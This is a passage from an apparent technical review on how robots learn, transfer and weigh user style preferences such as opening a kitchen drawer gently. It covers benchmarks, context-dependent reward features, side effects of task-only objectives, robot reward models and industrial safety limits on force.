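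*Dream to Remember* (2026) also leaves the policy frozen, but trains a small module to choose the random noise from which the policy generates its actions, so that they produce the desired behaviour. In two simulated benchmarks and on a real arm, this performed as well as fine-tuning on new tasks and preserved earlier skills substantially better. The method can only select actions that the policy can already generate, so it could not get a gentle pull from a policy that can only yank drawers.

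It is also possible to freeze nothing and penalise change instead. Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, fine-tune a policy on a reward learned from comparisons, with a penalty for departing from the old policy:

maximise reward − α × KL(new policy, old policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. Suppose the old policy pulls at 0.8 metres per second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the standard deviation stays the same, slowing the average to 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.2²/(2 × 0.1²) = 2, and slowing it to 0.2 gives 18. A change three times as large therefore incurs a penalty nine times as large, whether or not it endangers the task. Chen and colleagues report that the penalty prevents overfitting to the new preferences and helps preserve the original skill. But their reward compares single images, so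 it suits preferences about where objects end up better than preferences about speed.

Freezing a network also fixes its inputs, so a low-rank correction can't supply a missing sensor reading. In the peeling system, both the reward model and the correction use features from the frozen policy, which takes only greyscale images as input. The original policy worked much better with greyscale than with colour, and a colour version failed all five of its attempts on potatoes. But a user who wants the robot to cut the green patches off a potato would probably have to retrain the policy with colour images first.

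## Whether a learned style carries over to new tasks, settings and users

A user who has taught a robot to open one kitchen drawer gently will want it to open the next drawer the same way, and perhaps the cupboard doors too. The robot may be unable to open the new drawer, or may open it but go back to yanking. It may also carry the gentle style over to the cupboard doors and annoy a user who never wanted them opened so slowly.

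### Scoring the task and the style separately

The benchmark by Li and colleagues distinguishes a robot that fails the task from one that completes it in the wrong style. It has 312 simulated tasks and about 40,800 recorded attempts. Each task combines an instruction and a scene with a preference condition, which can be "no preference". For each skill, one person gave a single demonstration, and a motion planner produced many variations of it. To generate attempts for "speed up", for example, the software gives the arm fewer intermediate points to pass through.

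Every attempt receives a label d of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for how well it met the preference. With N attempts, and success equal to 1 or 0, the score is

preference satisfaction = (1/N) × Σ success × d

This is a gate like the one described earlier, so a failed attempt scores 0 however graceful it was. Preference satisfaction can therefore drop just because the robot fails more often, even if its successful attempts are as gentle as before.

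Li and colleagues first tested six vision-language-action models that had not been trained on preferences. Each model received the preference in words after the task instruction. The table shows the results for preferences about motion, such as "slow down", and about skills, such as "pick by handle".

| Model | Success, motion | Satisfaction, motion | Success, skill | Satisfaction, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
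| π0.5 | 97.5% | 24.4% | 100% | 25.0% |
| π0-fast | 80.0% | 27.6% | 73.1% | 18.3% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 90.0% | 20.7% | 76.9% | 11.5% |
| UniVLA | 90.0% | 10.2% | 71.8% | 3.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70.0% | 7.3% | 64.1% | 3.2% |
| SmolVLA | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

π0.5, the best model, may have met none of the preferences, although its scores could suggest that it met one in four. Its satisfaction score is exactly a quarter of its success rate in both categories, as is π0-fast's for skills. This would happen if every success were labelled 1/4, most likely because that is the usual label for doing the task in the ordinary way. Li and colleagues say that π0.5 completed the tasks while ignoring the preferences, which fits this explanation, but they don't define the four labels individually.

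A success doesn't always score 1/4. UniVLA's successes on motion tasks averaged 0.11, so many must have scored 0. For motion preferences, the labels come from sorting measurements such as speed into bins. If the request was to speed up, an attempt at normal speed might fall into the second-lowest bin and a slow one into the lowest. A satisfaction score of 25 percent is probably close to what a robot would get without receiving the preference.

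Results differed for the third category, preferences from a user's profile. π0.5 succeeded in 97.6 percent of tasks without a preference but 19.1 percent of tasks with a profile, and its satisfaction score was also 19.1 percent. Success and satisfaction were identical for all six models. This suggests that a robot that fetched a green object for someone who likes red ones usually failed the task itself, even though the benchmark requires preferences to leave the goal unchanged. Many of these preferences therefore seem to be functional in practice.

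Li and colleagues also report an overall satisfaction score of 37.9 percent for π0.5, which is higher than its score in any of the three categories. An average of the three could not be that high, so the category scores are a safer guide. Li and colleagues did not test the newer π0.7, whose training includes labels for speed and quality.

### Good results in familiar layouts

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 to imitate demonstrations that followed the preferences. They used no reward function, and only the demonstrations and the wording of the instruction contained information about style. They compared three ways of using the data. "Ordinary" data means demonstrations without preferences from LIBERO, the older benchmark that theirs builds on.

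| Training data | Success without a preference | Success with a preference | Satisfaction | Satisfaction when the task description contains the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data only | not reported | 85.0% | 82.5% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary and preference data mixed | 91.0% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 70.1% |
| Ordinary data first, then preference data | 52.3% | 74.8% | 74.7% | 68.3% |

The model scored over 80 percent on satisfaction, so it can follow these preferences once it has seen examples. Training on the two kinds of data in sequence made it much worse at ordinary tasks, the same kind of forgetting described in the previous section. Hu, Shim and colleagues found little forgetting in similar models, but they used reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts, while this model was trained only by imitation.

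Mixing the data avoided most of the forgetting but made the model worse at satisfying motion preferences, which the averages don't show. Satisfaction for skill preferences rose from 76.7 percent with preference data only to 89.3 percent with mixed data, while satisfaction for motion preferences fell from 85.4 to 66.1 percent. Sequential training gave a similar 67.4 percent for motion. Motion satisfaction may have fallen partly because people recorded the ordinary demonstrations by remote control, at whatever pace came naturally, and the model learned some of that pace.

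The last column covers instructions that work the preference into the description of the task instead of stating it separately. Some keep the key words of the preference. Others only imply it, for example by mentioning that a mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, which means the robot should pick it up by the handle. Both models trained on ordinary data did far better on these instructions than the one that was not, and the order of training made little difference.

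In new layouts, the model trained only on preference data did much worse, although the tasks and preferences were the same. Success fell from 85.0 to 37.5 percent and satisfaction from 82.5 to 28.4 percent. Failed tasks account for about 46 of the 54 points of satisfaction lost, and a poorer match to the preferred style in successful attempts accounts for the other 8. In familiar layouts, successful attempts had an average label of 82.5/85.0 = 0.97. If they had kept that average in the new layouts, satisfaction would have been about 36 percent.

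Among successful attempts in new layouts, the average style label was still 0.94 for skills but 0.61 for user profiles, where the robot often completed the task with the wrong object. These averages may be too favourable, because the robot probably succeeded most often in the layouts that most resembled its training data. Li and colleagues evaluated a single trained model ten times, so their error margins don't cover differences between training runs.

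More varied training data helped. The same total of about 2,250 demonstrations worked better spread over five layouts than concentrated in two. *Assistax* had a similar result with people, as robots trained with more partners coped better with unfamiliar ones. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks in the same layouts, but without a preference, also helped. Suppose every drawer in one kitchen opens gently in the training data. A policy could learn to pull slowly whenever it sees that kitchen and ignore the word "gently". Adding ordinary pulls from the same kitchen makes the word the only way to tell which pull to imitate. When both the layout and the task were new, however, success and satisfaction stayed far below their levels in familiar settings.

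### Two requests at once

A user might ask a robot to open a drawer gently and from the left when it has only learned to do each separately. Li and colleagues tested such combinations. The policy succeeded in 58.3 percent of attempts under the conditions it had trained on. When it had to combine two preferences for the first time, it completed the task and met both preferences in 25 percent of attempts.

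The reverse test was harder. The policy trained on one preference alone and on both together, then had to follow the other preference by itself. It completed the task in 37.5 percent of attempts, but its satisfaction score was 0. These successes did not receive even the label 1/4, which is another reason to doubt that the label has one fixed meaning. A robot that has seen gentle pulls only from the left may therefore be unable to pull gently from the right.

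Li and colleagues also tested the policy on pairs of contradictory preferences. They scored each attempt on whichever preference it met better, so a policy could have received a perfect score by following only one. Satisfaction still fell from 63.4 to 47.8 percent, and the policy did not consistently favor either preference.

When a preference conflicted with the task, the policy completed the task in 33.3 percent of attempts, followed the preference instead in 29.2 percent, and did neither in 37.5 percent. Li and colleagues' scoring gives the task priority, but the policy's training didn't. A policy that learns by imitation has no λ or strict ordering of objectives to resolve a conflict it has never seen. The benchmark doesn't test whether a robot notices the conflict and asks the user what to do, which would often be the best response.

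### Nobody wanted the preferences

Fifteen people rated how plausible the benchmark's preferences would be in a real household, and the average was 8.35 out of 10. Motion preferences scored highest, at 9.25, and user profiles lowest, at 7.73. The preferences are therefore believable, but no participant lived with a robot that followed them. The designers chose and wrote each preference and decided how to measure it, so "slow down" means the same thing for every user and is scripted as the right behavior in every new layout.

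The benchmark can therefore test whether a robot keeps following a preference in a new setting, but not whether a person would still have that preference there. Researchers have to ask people whether they want the same style in different tasks. The benchmark also doesn't include real robots, preferences that people express in ways other than language, or preferences that change over time.

### Preferences that change with the task

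In 2026, Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera let people choose how a robot arm should reproduce a movement they had demonstrated. The robot generated Pareto-optimal versions of the movement, which struck different balances between objectives such as smoothness. The first study offered 10 people a limited set of options, to check that these were the right objectives and that Pareto-optimal versions were suitable choices. In the second, 20 people used a graphical interface to explore the options for several tasks while the system estimated their preferences.

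*Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, a press release from the study's publisher, ELSP, describes how a participant might first demonstrate putting a dish into a dishwasher and go through several rounds of choices. The participant would then demonstrate closing the dishwasher, and the robot would start from the preference it had learned from the dish task.

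That starting point was often wrong. People wanted significantly different amounts of smoothness in different tasks, and preferences also varied from person to person. Still, people tended to like smooth motion and wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved themselves. Participants in the driving study by Basu and colleagues similarly preferred a more defensive style than their own. A manufacturer could reasonably make a robot smoother than its demonstrations by default, but would still have to let users adjust the smoothness for each task.

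The study covered only short tasks and one robot arm. The result also depends on the choice to measure smoothness, a physical property of a movement. Someone could want different amounts of smoothness in two tasks for the same reason, such as not wanting to break anything.

A study of assembly work supports the idea that preferences carry over better when the features are more abstract. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, 19 participants did a 6-step task that took about four minutes and a 17-step task that took about nine. The preferences concerned the order of the steps. Some people like to do the tiring steps first and others leave them until last, and people also tend to avoid switching between parts or tools. The researchers concluded that one set of features, based on effort and movement, could represent a person's preferences in both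 tasks.

This doesn't contradict Hertel and colleagues, because the order of steps is a different kind of style from the smoothness of a movement. A preference for doing tiring steps first can apply to any assembly task, but someone has to work out which steps of the new task are tiring. Similarly, a robot could apply a preference for protecting fragile things to a new drawer, but only if it could tell how much a fast pull endangers each drawer's contents.

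### When the stove is hot

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) propose a way for a robot to learn how a person's preference applies in different contexts. Their example is a robot arm that carries things around a kitchen. The arm can pass right over the stove when the stove is off, but should keep some distance when it is warm and stay further away when it is on high. A standard method might treat these as three different rewards. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues argue that the person wants safety in all three cases, and that the heat only changes how much the distance from the stove matters.

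They put a step between the features and the reward. For each feature φ, such as distance from the stove, a small neural network takes φ and the whole state s and outputs a calibrated feature φ′. The reward is then a weighted sum of calibrated features:

R = θ1·φ1′ + θ2·φ2′ + …

The weights θ represent the user's preference and stay the same when the context changes, while the networks represent the effect of the context. Suppose φ′ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a pull protects what is in the drawer. With wine glasses inside, a yank might score 0.1 and a slow pull 0.9. With tea towels inside, both might score 0.9. If θ is 2 in both cases, the slow pull earns 1.6 more reward than the yank when the drawer holds glasses, and the same reward when it holds towels.

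To train the networks, the robot shows the person two states and asks which one better respects a particular feature. For example, it might ask about distance from a laptop and show an empty mug in one state and a full mug dangerously close to the laptop in the other. Most people would pick the empty mug. The person can also answer that the two states are equal, for instance if the question is about distance from the stove and the stove is off in both, so the arm's distance from it doesn't matter.

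Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with φ′ in place of the reward. A tie counts as half a vote for each state, so the loss is lowest when both have the same φ′. The network can therefore learn from ties that a feature doesn't matter in some contexts. After the features are calibrated, the person says which of two states they prefer, over a series of comparisons, and the robot learns θ from the answers. A different user, or the same user with different priorities, can keep the calibrated features and change only θ.

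Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. The relevant context was the heat of the stove together with the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness. They compared it with alternatives that learned a shared representation from 1, 10, 25 or 50 training preferences and learned the effects of context only implicitly. Their method needed a tenth as many preference comparisons to learn an equally accurate reward. With only 5 to 10 comparisons, it was up to 15 percent better.

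The saving applies only to the final comparisons. Before that, each method had used 100 answers to learn its representation, or 300 when context affected all three features. With 100 answers, the weakest alternative had only two for each of the 50 training preferences. The new method also had an advantage in the easier test, where it was given the identity of the context-dependent feature in advance. Its lead was smaller when all three features depended on context.

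The simulated people also fitted the theory perfectly, because the program answering for them used fixed weights on calibrated features. The experiment shows that the method is efficient if people's preferences have this structure, but it doesn't test whether they do.

Even so, the method didn't fully learn the paper's opening example. In simulation, it failed to capture that distance from the stove doesn't matter when the stove is off, or that the corresponding feature doesn't matter when the cup is empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of questions, which rarely covered those exact conditions.

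### How much people differ

Twelve people then taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person depending on the utensil's sharpness, and how far to stay from the stove depending on the stove's heat. They answered 100 questions about each. Afterwards they rated the original feature and versions trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers, without knowing which was which. They rated all three trained versions significantly higher than the original. Ratings also improved significantly from 25 to 50 answers, then levelled off.

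For distance from a person, six of the twelve participants wanted broadly the same thing, and the other six described five variations. For distance from the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. A factory setting based on the most common answer would therefore have suited about half of them. Avaei and colleagues saw similar variety in their tomato-carrying study.

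People disagreed here about how context affects a single feature. This complicates the stove example, where one might expect them to agree on what heat does and differ only in how much they value safety. So a robot can't assume that calibrated features learned from one user will suit the next. Teaching them is also a substantial job for a new user, at 50 answers per feature, although the user could reuse the results in many tasks.

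### Has the preference changed, or only its importance?

A person might want the robot to move smoothly when it loads a dish but not when it closes the dishwasher. They may have a different preference for each task. Or they may want the same outcome in both, such as no broken dishes, and smoothness may contribute less to that outcome when the robot closes the door.

Choices within each task can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose a penalty of 0.5 times peak speed fits a user's choices for the drawer of glasses, and a penalty of 0.1 times peak speed fits their choices for the drawer of tea towels. For the tea towels, the weight may have fallen to 0.1, or it may still be 0.5 with a calibrated speed that is a fifth of the measured speed. Both explanations give the same penalty, so they predict the same choices.

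Researchers would learn more by varying the task and the context independently. Suppose a user likes the drawer of glasses to take 3 seconds to open and the drawer of tea towels to take 1 second. The researchers then ask about closing the same two drawers. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

| | Glasses | Tea towels |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, as the user prefers | 3 seconds | 1 second |
| Closing, if only the contents matter | 3 seconds | 1 second |
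| Closing, if the user also cares less about gentleness when closing | 1.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

A study that only compared opening a container of glasses with closing one of tea towels would find a difference whether it came from the action or the contents. The dishwasher comparison has this weakness, because loading a dish and closing the door differ both in the action and in what could break. Repeating it with china and plastic dishes, and with a full and an empty dishwasher, would show how much of the difference comes from the contents.

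A second test would be to ask a person how context affects each feature in two tasks, learn the weights θ from comparisons in the first task only, and then predict the person's choices in the second. If those predictions were as good as ones from weights learned in the second task, a change in importance would be enough to explain the difference between the tasks. If they were clearly worse, the preference itself may have changed, although the robot could also be missing a feature. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues have done the first step with real people, who judged individual features, but they did the later steps only in simulation.

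A reversal would be the clearest sign of a changed preference. A feature can matter less in a new context, or not at all, but a change in importance alone can't make someone who likes slow drawers want fast ones. Even then, one could argue that the user always wanted "convenience", which sometimes requires speed. As with vaguely worded goals, any two preferences become the same if the description is general enough. Researchers can therefore test the claim that the preference stays fixed only if they name the features before they look at the choices.

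The evidence doesn't yet favour either explanation, so a robot could start with the weights from the last task and ask a few questions before relying on them. It would also need to sense the context. The parent of the sleeping child may insist on a quiet drawer at eight in the evening, when the child is asleep, and not care at noon, when the child is awake. Because the child is in the next room, the robot's state doesn't include whether the child is asleep, and the parent would seem to the robot to want different things from the same drawer.

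## What a task-only objective leaves out

When a robot opens a drawer near a sleeping child, usually neither its state nor its reward includes the child. If the reward depends only on whether the drawer is open, the robot has no incentive to be quiet, and discounting gives it an incentive to be fast.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. A reward that covers only one aspect of the room gives the robot no reason to protect the rest, so it may do serious damage for even a tiny advantage in the task.

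The advantage can be tiny for the drawer too. To avoid the bang, the robot could pull at 0.8 metres per second for 35 centimetres and at 0.1 for the last five. This takes 0.94 seconds instead of 0.5, which lowers the score from 0.975 to 0.953 with the earlier discount of 0.95 per second. A robot that maximises this score will choose the faster pull because it scores 0.022 higher, even though the bang wakes the child.

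A designer can add a penalty for damaging the vase, but a room contains many other things a robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore discuss penalising any change to the surroundings relative to what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This might protect the vase, but it does little to make the robot act in the preferred style. The yank and the slow pull both leave the drawer open, so a penalty based on the final state of the kitchen is the same for both unless something breaks.

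*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that discussions of side effects have often focused on catastrophes, although many side effects are milder. For example, a robot that pushes a box over a rug may dirty the rug. Most failures of style are similarly mild.

### How much an omission can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when an incomplete objective does harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives the robot an objective that includes only some of them. The main assumptions are:

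- The person always prefers more of each attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.
- The robot keeps improving its objective until it approaches the best achievable value.

Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher.

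The person may still be better off overall, so a second theorem addresses harm. It requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states at least as good as any given level must form a closed and bounded set.) Then, for any given outcome, the robot eventually produces one at least as bad, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so this guarantee of harm holds only when the condition does.

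For example, suppose a drawer has to travel 0.40 metres and the user dislikes both waiting and fast movement. Their dissatisfaction is T + 10v, where T is the duration in seconds and v is the speed in metres per second. To cover the distance, T × v must be at least 0.40.

| Duration | Speed | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 0.05 m/s | 8.5 |
| 2 s | 0.2 m/s | 4.0 |
| 0.5 s | 0.8 m/s | 8.5 |
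| 0.2 s | 2 m/s | 20.2 |
| 0.1 s | 4 m/s | 40.1 |

If the robot starts with the eight-second pull and training rewards only speed, the user becomes more satisfied until the pull takes two seconds. Any further gain in speed makes the user less satisfied, and at half a second they are only as satisfied as they were at eight. Satisfaction then keeps falling until the pull is as fast as the motor allows.

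The assumptions don't always hold. If the robot can grip either end of the handle equally quickly, optimizing for speed doesn't favor the end the user dislikes. The damage may also be limited by how many glasses the drawer holds. A policy that imitates people doesn't push any objective to its limit, so it will tend to move at roughly its demonstrators' pace.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can avoid the harm by regularly updating the objective to include whatever currently matters most. In the example, the user would ask for speed until the pull takes two seconds and then ask for gentleness. The guarantee holds only if the robot changes things slightly between updates and doesn't waste resources. A person who pushes the arm whenever it moves too fast is updating the objective in this way.

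### Would a complete list of outcomes be enough?

One could argue that the designer described the task badly. If success required that the drawer be open, the glasses unbroken, the child still asleep and nobody startled, the robot would have to be gentle wherever gentleness mattered, and the reward wouldn't need a separate style term.

Rewarding the outcome works well when people want gentleness only for its results. With a reward for keeping a child asleep, the robot can pull quickly and brake at the end, and it can move faster whenever the child is awake, without a new instruction.

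A task-only objective works less well when bad results are rare. Suppose yanking a drawer open breaks a glass once in 200 attempts on average. A robot that yanks the drawer 100 times then has a 61 percent chance of breaking nothing and learning nothing about the danger. A penalty on acceleration gives it feedback on every pull. Other bad results, such as drawer rails wearing out after ten years, come too late to be useful in training.

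To check that nobody is startled, the robot has to watch people's reactions or predict them from its own motion. The prediction would depend on speed, noise and distance from the person, so the designer would need style features anyway.

Some people also care how a robot does a task, apart from the results. Few mourners, for example, would accept a robot that carried a coffin at a jog, even if the coffin arrived on time and undamaged. One test for such a preference is to hold all other results fixed and ask whether the user would still mind the robot yanking the drawer if the house were empty and the drawer indestructible. A user who would still mind values gentleness for more than its results, so no list of those results can capture the preference.

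A style preference can always be written formally as an outcome, such as "the coffin travelled slowly", if the state includes the robot's history. But this outcome is still a style term, and the engineer still has to measure slowness and decide how much it counts. So outcomes can replace style terms when style is only a means to an end and the robot can observe that end often enough to learn from it.

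### What a kitchen reveals about its owner

People leave many preferences unstated because their homes already satisfy them. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer such preferences from the state of the home. If a robot enters a room where people have been walking around an intact vase, those people probably care about it, since careless people would probably have broken it by now.

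Their algorithm considers many possible sets of reward weights. For each set, it adds up the probabilities of all the past behaviour that could have produced the room as it is today:

P(room today | weights) = Σ P(past behaviour | weights)

It then looks for the weights that make today's room most likely.

Suppose a robot finds a drawer of wine glasses, and the owner has opened the drawer once a day for a year without breaking a glass. If yanking the drawer open breaks a glass one time in 200, an owner who always yanks has a 16 percent chance of getting through the year without a breakage, while an owner who is always gentle has a chance close to 100 percent. If both habits seemed equally likely beforehand, the robot should now be about 86 percent sure that the owner is gentle, provided it knows that nobody has replaced any glasses.

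A drawer of tea towels would look the same after a year of gentle use as after a year of banging. Shah and colleagues give a similar example, in which walking on a carpet leaves no trace, so one can learn little from the room about whether people mind. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), by contrast, a pristine carpet shows that people have avoided it, because footsteps would have marked it. The lack of traces is a serious limitation for learning style, since a calm movement rarely leaves a mark. There are exceptions, such as felt pads on the drawer's end stop, which would suggest that someone minds the bang.

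In small simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase and a moving toy train. It also learned to collect apples after seeing some in a basket. It failed to protect the vase when the vase was far from any route the person would have taken, because the intact vase was then no evidence that the person cared about it. It succeeded when it didn't know where the person had started, since it then considered more routes. A robot that can pull a drawer open much faster than any person has a similar problem, because the state of the kitchen doesn't show how its owner feels about speeds nobody has tried.

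The algorithm needed hand-written features and a complete model of how the world works. Its inferred preferences also tend to favour leaving things as they are. A robot asked to open a drawer might infer from finding it shut that its owner likes it shut, which conflicts with the request. Shah and colleagues added the inferred and stated rewards together using a weight they tuned, but they suggest that the robot could instead ask the person about the conflict.

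In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a model infers a preference from examples of the user's behaviour. A planner then receives that preference in words, along with the instruction and the scene. Comparing the planner's results with the inferred preference and with the true one shows how much of the error comes from misreading the user and how much from poor planning. The output is a sequence of actions, so the method suits preferences about which objects to use or what to do first better than preferences about force.

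### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function itself as a clue. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the settings they have in mind:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ)

Here φ holds the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those settings, and β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards.

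In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and doesn't think of lava. The weight on lava doesn't affect how the robot behaves on grass and dirt, so the written reward is no evidence of what that weight should be. The robot therefore considers many possible weights and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. In simulated grid worlds, this robot was much better at avoiding lava than one that simply maximized the written reward.

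Suppose a manufacturer tests a drawer robot only on tea towels, so the weight on breaking a glass could be −10, 0 or +10. In a drawer of glasses, a yank breaks one 30 percent of the time and a slow pull never does. If the robot averages over the three weights, they cancel out, and the yank scores higher, at 0.975 against 0.815 for the slow pull. If the robot uses the worst weight, −10, the yank scores 0.975 − 3 = −2.025, and the slow pull scores higher because it stays at 0.815.

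This caution can be excessive. If the slow pull broke a glass 10 percent of the time, its worst-case score would be −0.185, and the robot would leave the drawer shut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

The method also offers little protection for a style that the designer overlooked during testing. The robot yanked the drawer of tea towels in the tests, and the designer left the reward unchanged. Under the model's assumption, this is evidence that yanking is acceptable. One version of the algorithm even treats the written reward as if it were a set of demonstrations of the behaviour it produced in testing. If the designer looked only at the success rate, the robot would wrongly infer, with confidence, that the designer accepts yanking.

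### What general robot rewards measure

Recent rewards for general-purpose robots mostly measure success, progress and time. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, train a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence with this reward:

- −1 for each time step before the last
- 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeds
- a large penalty at the last step if it fails

Like the plain time penalty described earlier, this reward favours the yank over the slow pull. The policy learns from labelled actions rather than by maximising the reward directly. A second network predicts the time remaining until success, and training labels each action by whether it improved on that prediction by enough. The policy trains on actions with both labels and receives the "positive" label when the robot is in use.

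Style can still affect the reward through the definition of success, because people rate each attempt on several qualities and Amin and colleagues combine the ratings into one label. In one test, a folded shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot met this standard 97 percent of the time. A rater could similarly fail every attempt in which a drawer bangs. But the reward distinguishes two successful attempts only by how long they took.

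Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, train a vision-language model to score videos of attempts from 1 to 5, where 5 means the final state meets every requirement. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reprints the prompt, which includes the instruction to "judge only the final state without time limits". An open drawer looks the same whether it was yanked or pulled slowly, so both attempts should score 5, even if the task instruction includes the word "gently".

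RoboReward works well for its intended purpose. In one of its two real-robot tests, opening a drawer, training with its scores raised the success rate from 10 to 80 percent. Training with rewards that a person gave only for success raised it to 90 percent.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict progress, success and which of two videos better completes the task. The pairs contrast a success with a failure, more progress with less, the right task with the wrong one, or a normal video with a partly rewound one. None contrasts a gentle success with a rough one, although comparing pairs of attempts might seem better suited to capturing style.

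*Robometer* also reduces each video to eight frames, so that the model can't use a video's length as a shortcut for judging its quality. This removes most information about pace. In eight evenly spaced frames of a steady pull, the drawer moves about 6 centimetres between frames whether the pull takes half a second or four seconds.

A reward for progress can still make a robot gentler where roughness causes failure. Using *Robometer*'s rewards, a robot raised its success rate on one real task from 20 to 85 percent within 45 minutes and learned to avoid collisions. *ProcVLM* (2026), a newer reward model, also estimates progress.

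### Why success comes first, and for how long

There is a good case for rewarding success first. Suppose style counts only when the task succeeds, as with the gate described earlier, and perfect gentleness raises the score for a success from 1 to 1.5. A robot that gently opens a drawer in 10 percent of attempts averages at most 0.15, while one that yanks it open in 80 percent of attempts averages 0.80. Judgements of success also transfer more easily between users, because people are more likely to agree that a drawer is open than that a robot opened it nicely.

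The case for a task-only objective weakens as robots improve. On T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues' robot was already close to the maximum success rate before it practised on its own. Further training mainly increased how many items it folded per hour. When nearly every attempt succeeds, a reward for success and time becomes almost entirely a reward for speed. People also find it easiest to compare styles at this stage, so it would be a good time to add a style term. Faster folding could be rougher, but the study's two measures, success rate and successes per hour, wouldn't show it.

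Waiting until a robot can do its task before limiting how roughly it acts is riskier when a rough attempt can hurt someone. Limits on force against people therefore have to apply from the first attempt, even if the robot still fails at the task.

### Tastes and safety limits

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the current international safety standard for industrial robots. Its second part, on installing robots in workplaces, absorbed ISO/TS 15066, an older specification for robots that share space with people. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the method for limiting power and force is now a requirement. A table covering 29 body regions appears in an annex that is only informative.

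The limits depend on the kind of contact. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, explains that a body part can move away when the robot pushes it but not when the robot clamps it. Separate limits apply to force, which matters most for broad contact, and pressure, which matters most for sharp edges. *Cobot Safety*, a commercial guide, puts the force limit in the 2016 specification at 140 newtons for a clamped chest and about twice that for a brief push.

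These limits are far above what most people would call gentle. The simulated people in *Assistax* preferred contact forces of 1.5 to 3.5 newtons by default. Research on pain helped set the standard's limits. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), describes a study in which researchers pressed a small plunger against people to map their pain thresholds. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review, argues that newer experiments improve on the 2016 limits, partly by separating the onset of pain from the most pain a person can tolerate.

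The standard doesn't determine what a home robot may do. Its scope excludes situations where the public or non-working adults have access to the robot (ISO, 2025). It also excludes noise, so it wouldn't protect the sleeping child even in a workplace. ISO (2016) also excluded non-industrial robots from the older specification, but noted that its safety principles could be useful elsewhere.

One useful principle is to keep limits that protect people separate from the user's taste:

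maximise success + the user's style terms, subject to force on any person ≤ limit

The user can change the style terms but not the limit on force. If both were weighted terms in one sum, a user who cared enough about speed could make the robot faster by letting it use more force against someone else.

A user may ask a robot to be rough because they want a stuck drawer jerked open, or just because they enjoy a brisk robot. If they own the drawer and its contents, and nobody else is affected, the robot should generally comply. Overriding them would replace their taste with the manufacturer's. Amodei and colleagues similarly note that a robot doesn't need to avoid side effects that everyone likes.

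The answer changes when a preference burdens someone else. A lodger can't decide how much noise the neighbours should put up with, though a parent can reasonably decide that for their own child. A request for a harder back scrub is more difficult to judge, because the user accepts the force themselves. A massage therapist may press hard enough to hurt if the client agrees, but a robot would have to confirm that the person it is scrubbing is the one who agreed, and be able to detect if they changed their mind.

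### When to ask and when to assume

A robot that asks about everything would be tiresome, so it has to weigh the bother of asking against the harm of guessing wrong. If it opens a single drawer gently for a user who wanted speed, it wastes only 2.4 seconds, the difference between the three-second pull and the 0.6-second yank, and asking would probably take longer. Yanking the drawer when the user wanted gentleness could break a glass. The robot should therefore start gently without asking.

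Over 1,000 openings, though, those 2.4 seconds add up to 40 minutes. Asking the user once would be worthwhile if the robot remembers the answer and when it applies. The robot could ask after the first few slow pulls, when the user has seen how much longer a gentle pull takes.

Assuming that gentleness is best isn't always safe. If someone needs an inhaler from the drawer, pulling slowly or stopping to ask could do more harm than breaking a glass. The robot should then open the drawer as fast as the limits on force against people allow. Asking is most useful when either guess could turn out badly and there is time to wait for an answer, as when a drawer of glasses is stuck and only a hard pull will open it.
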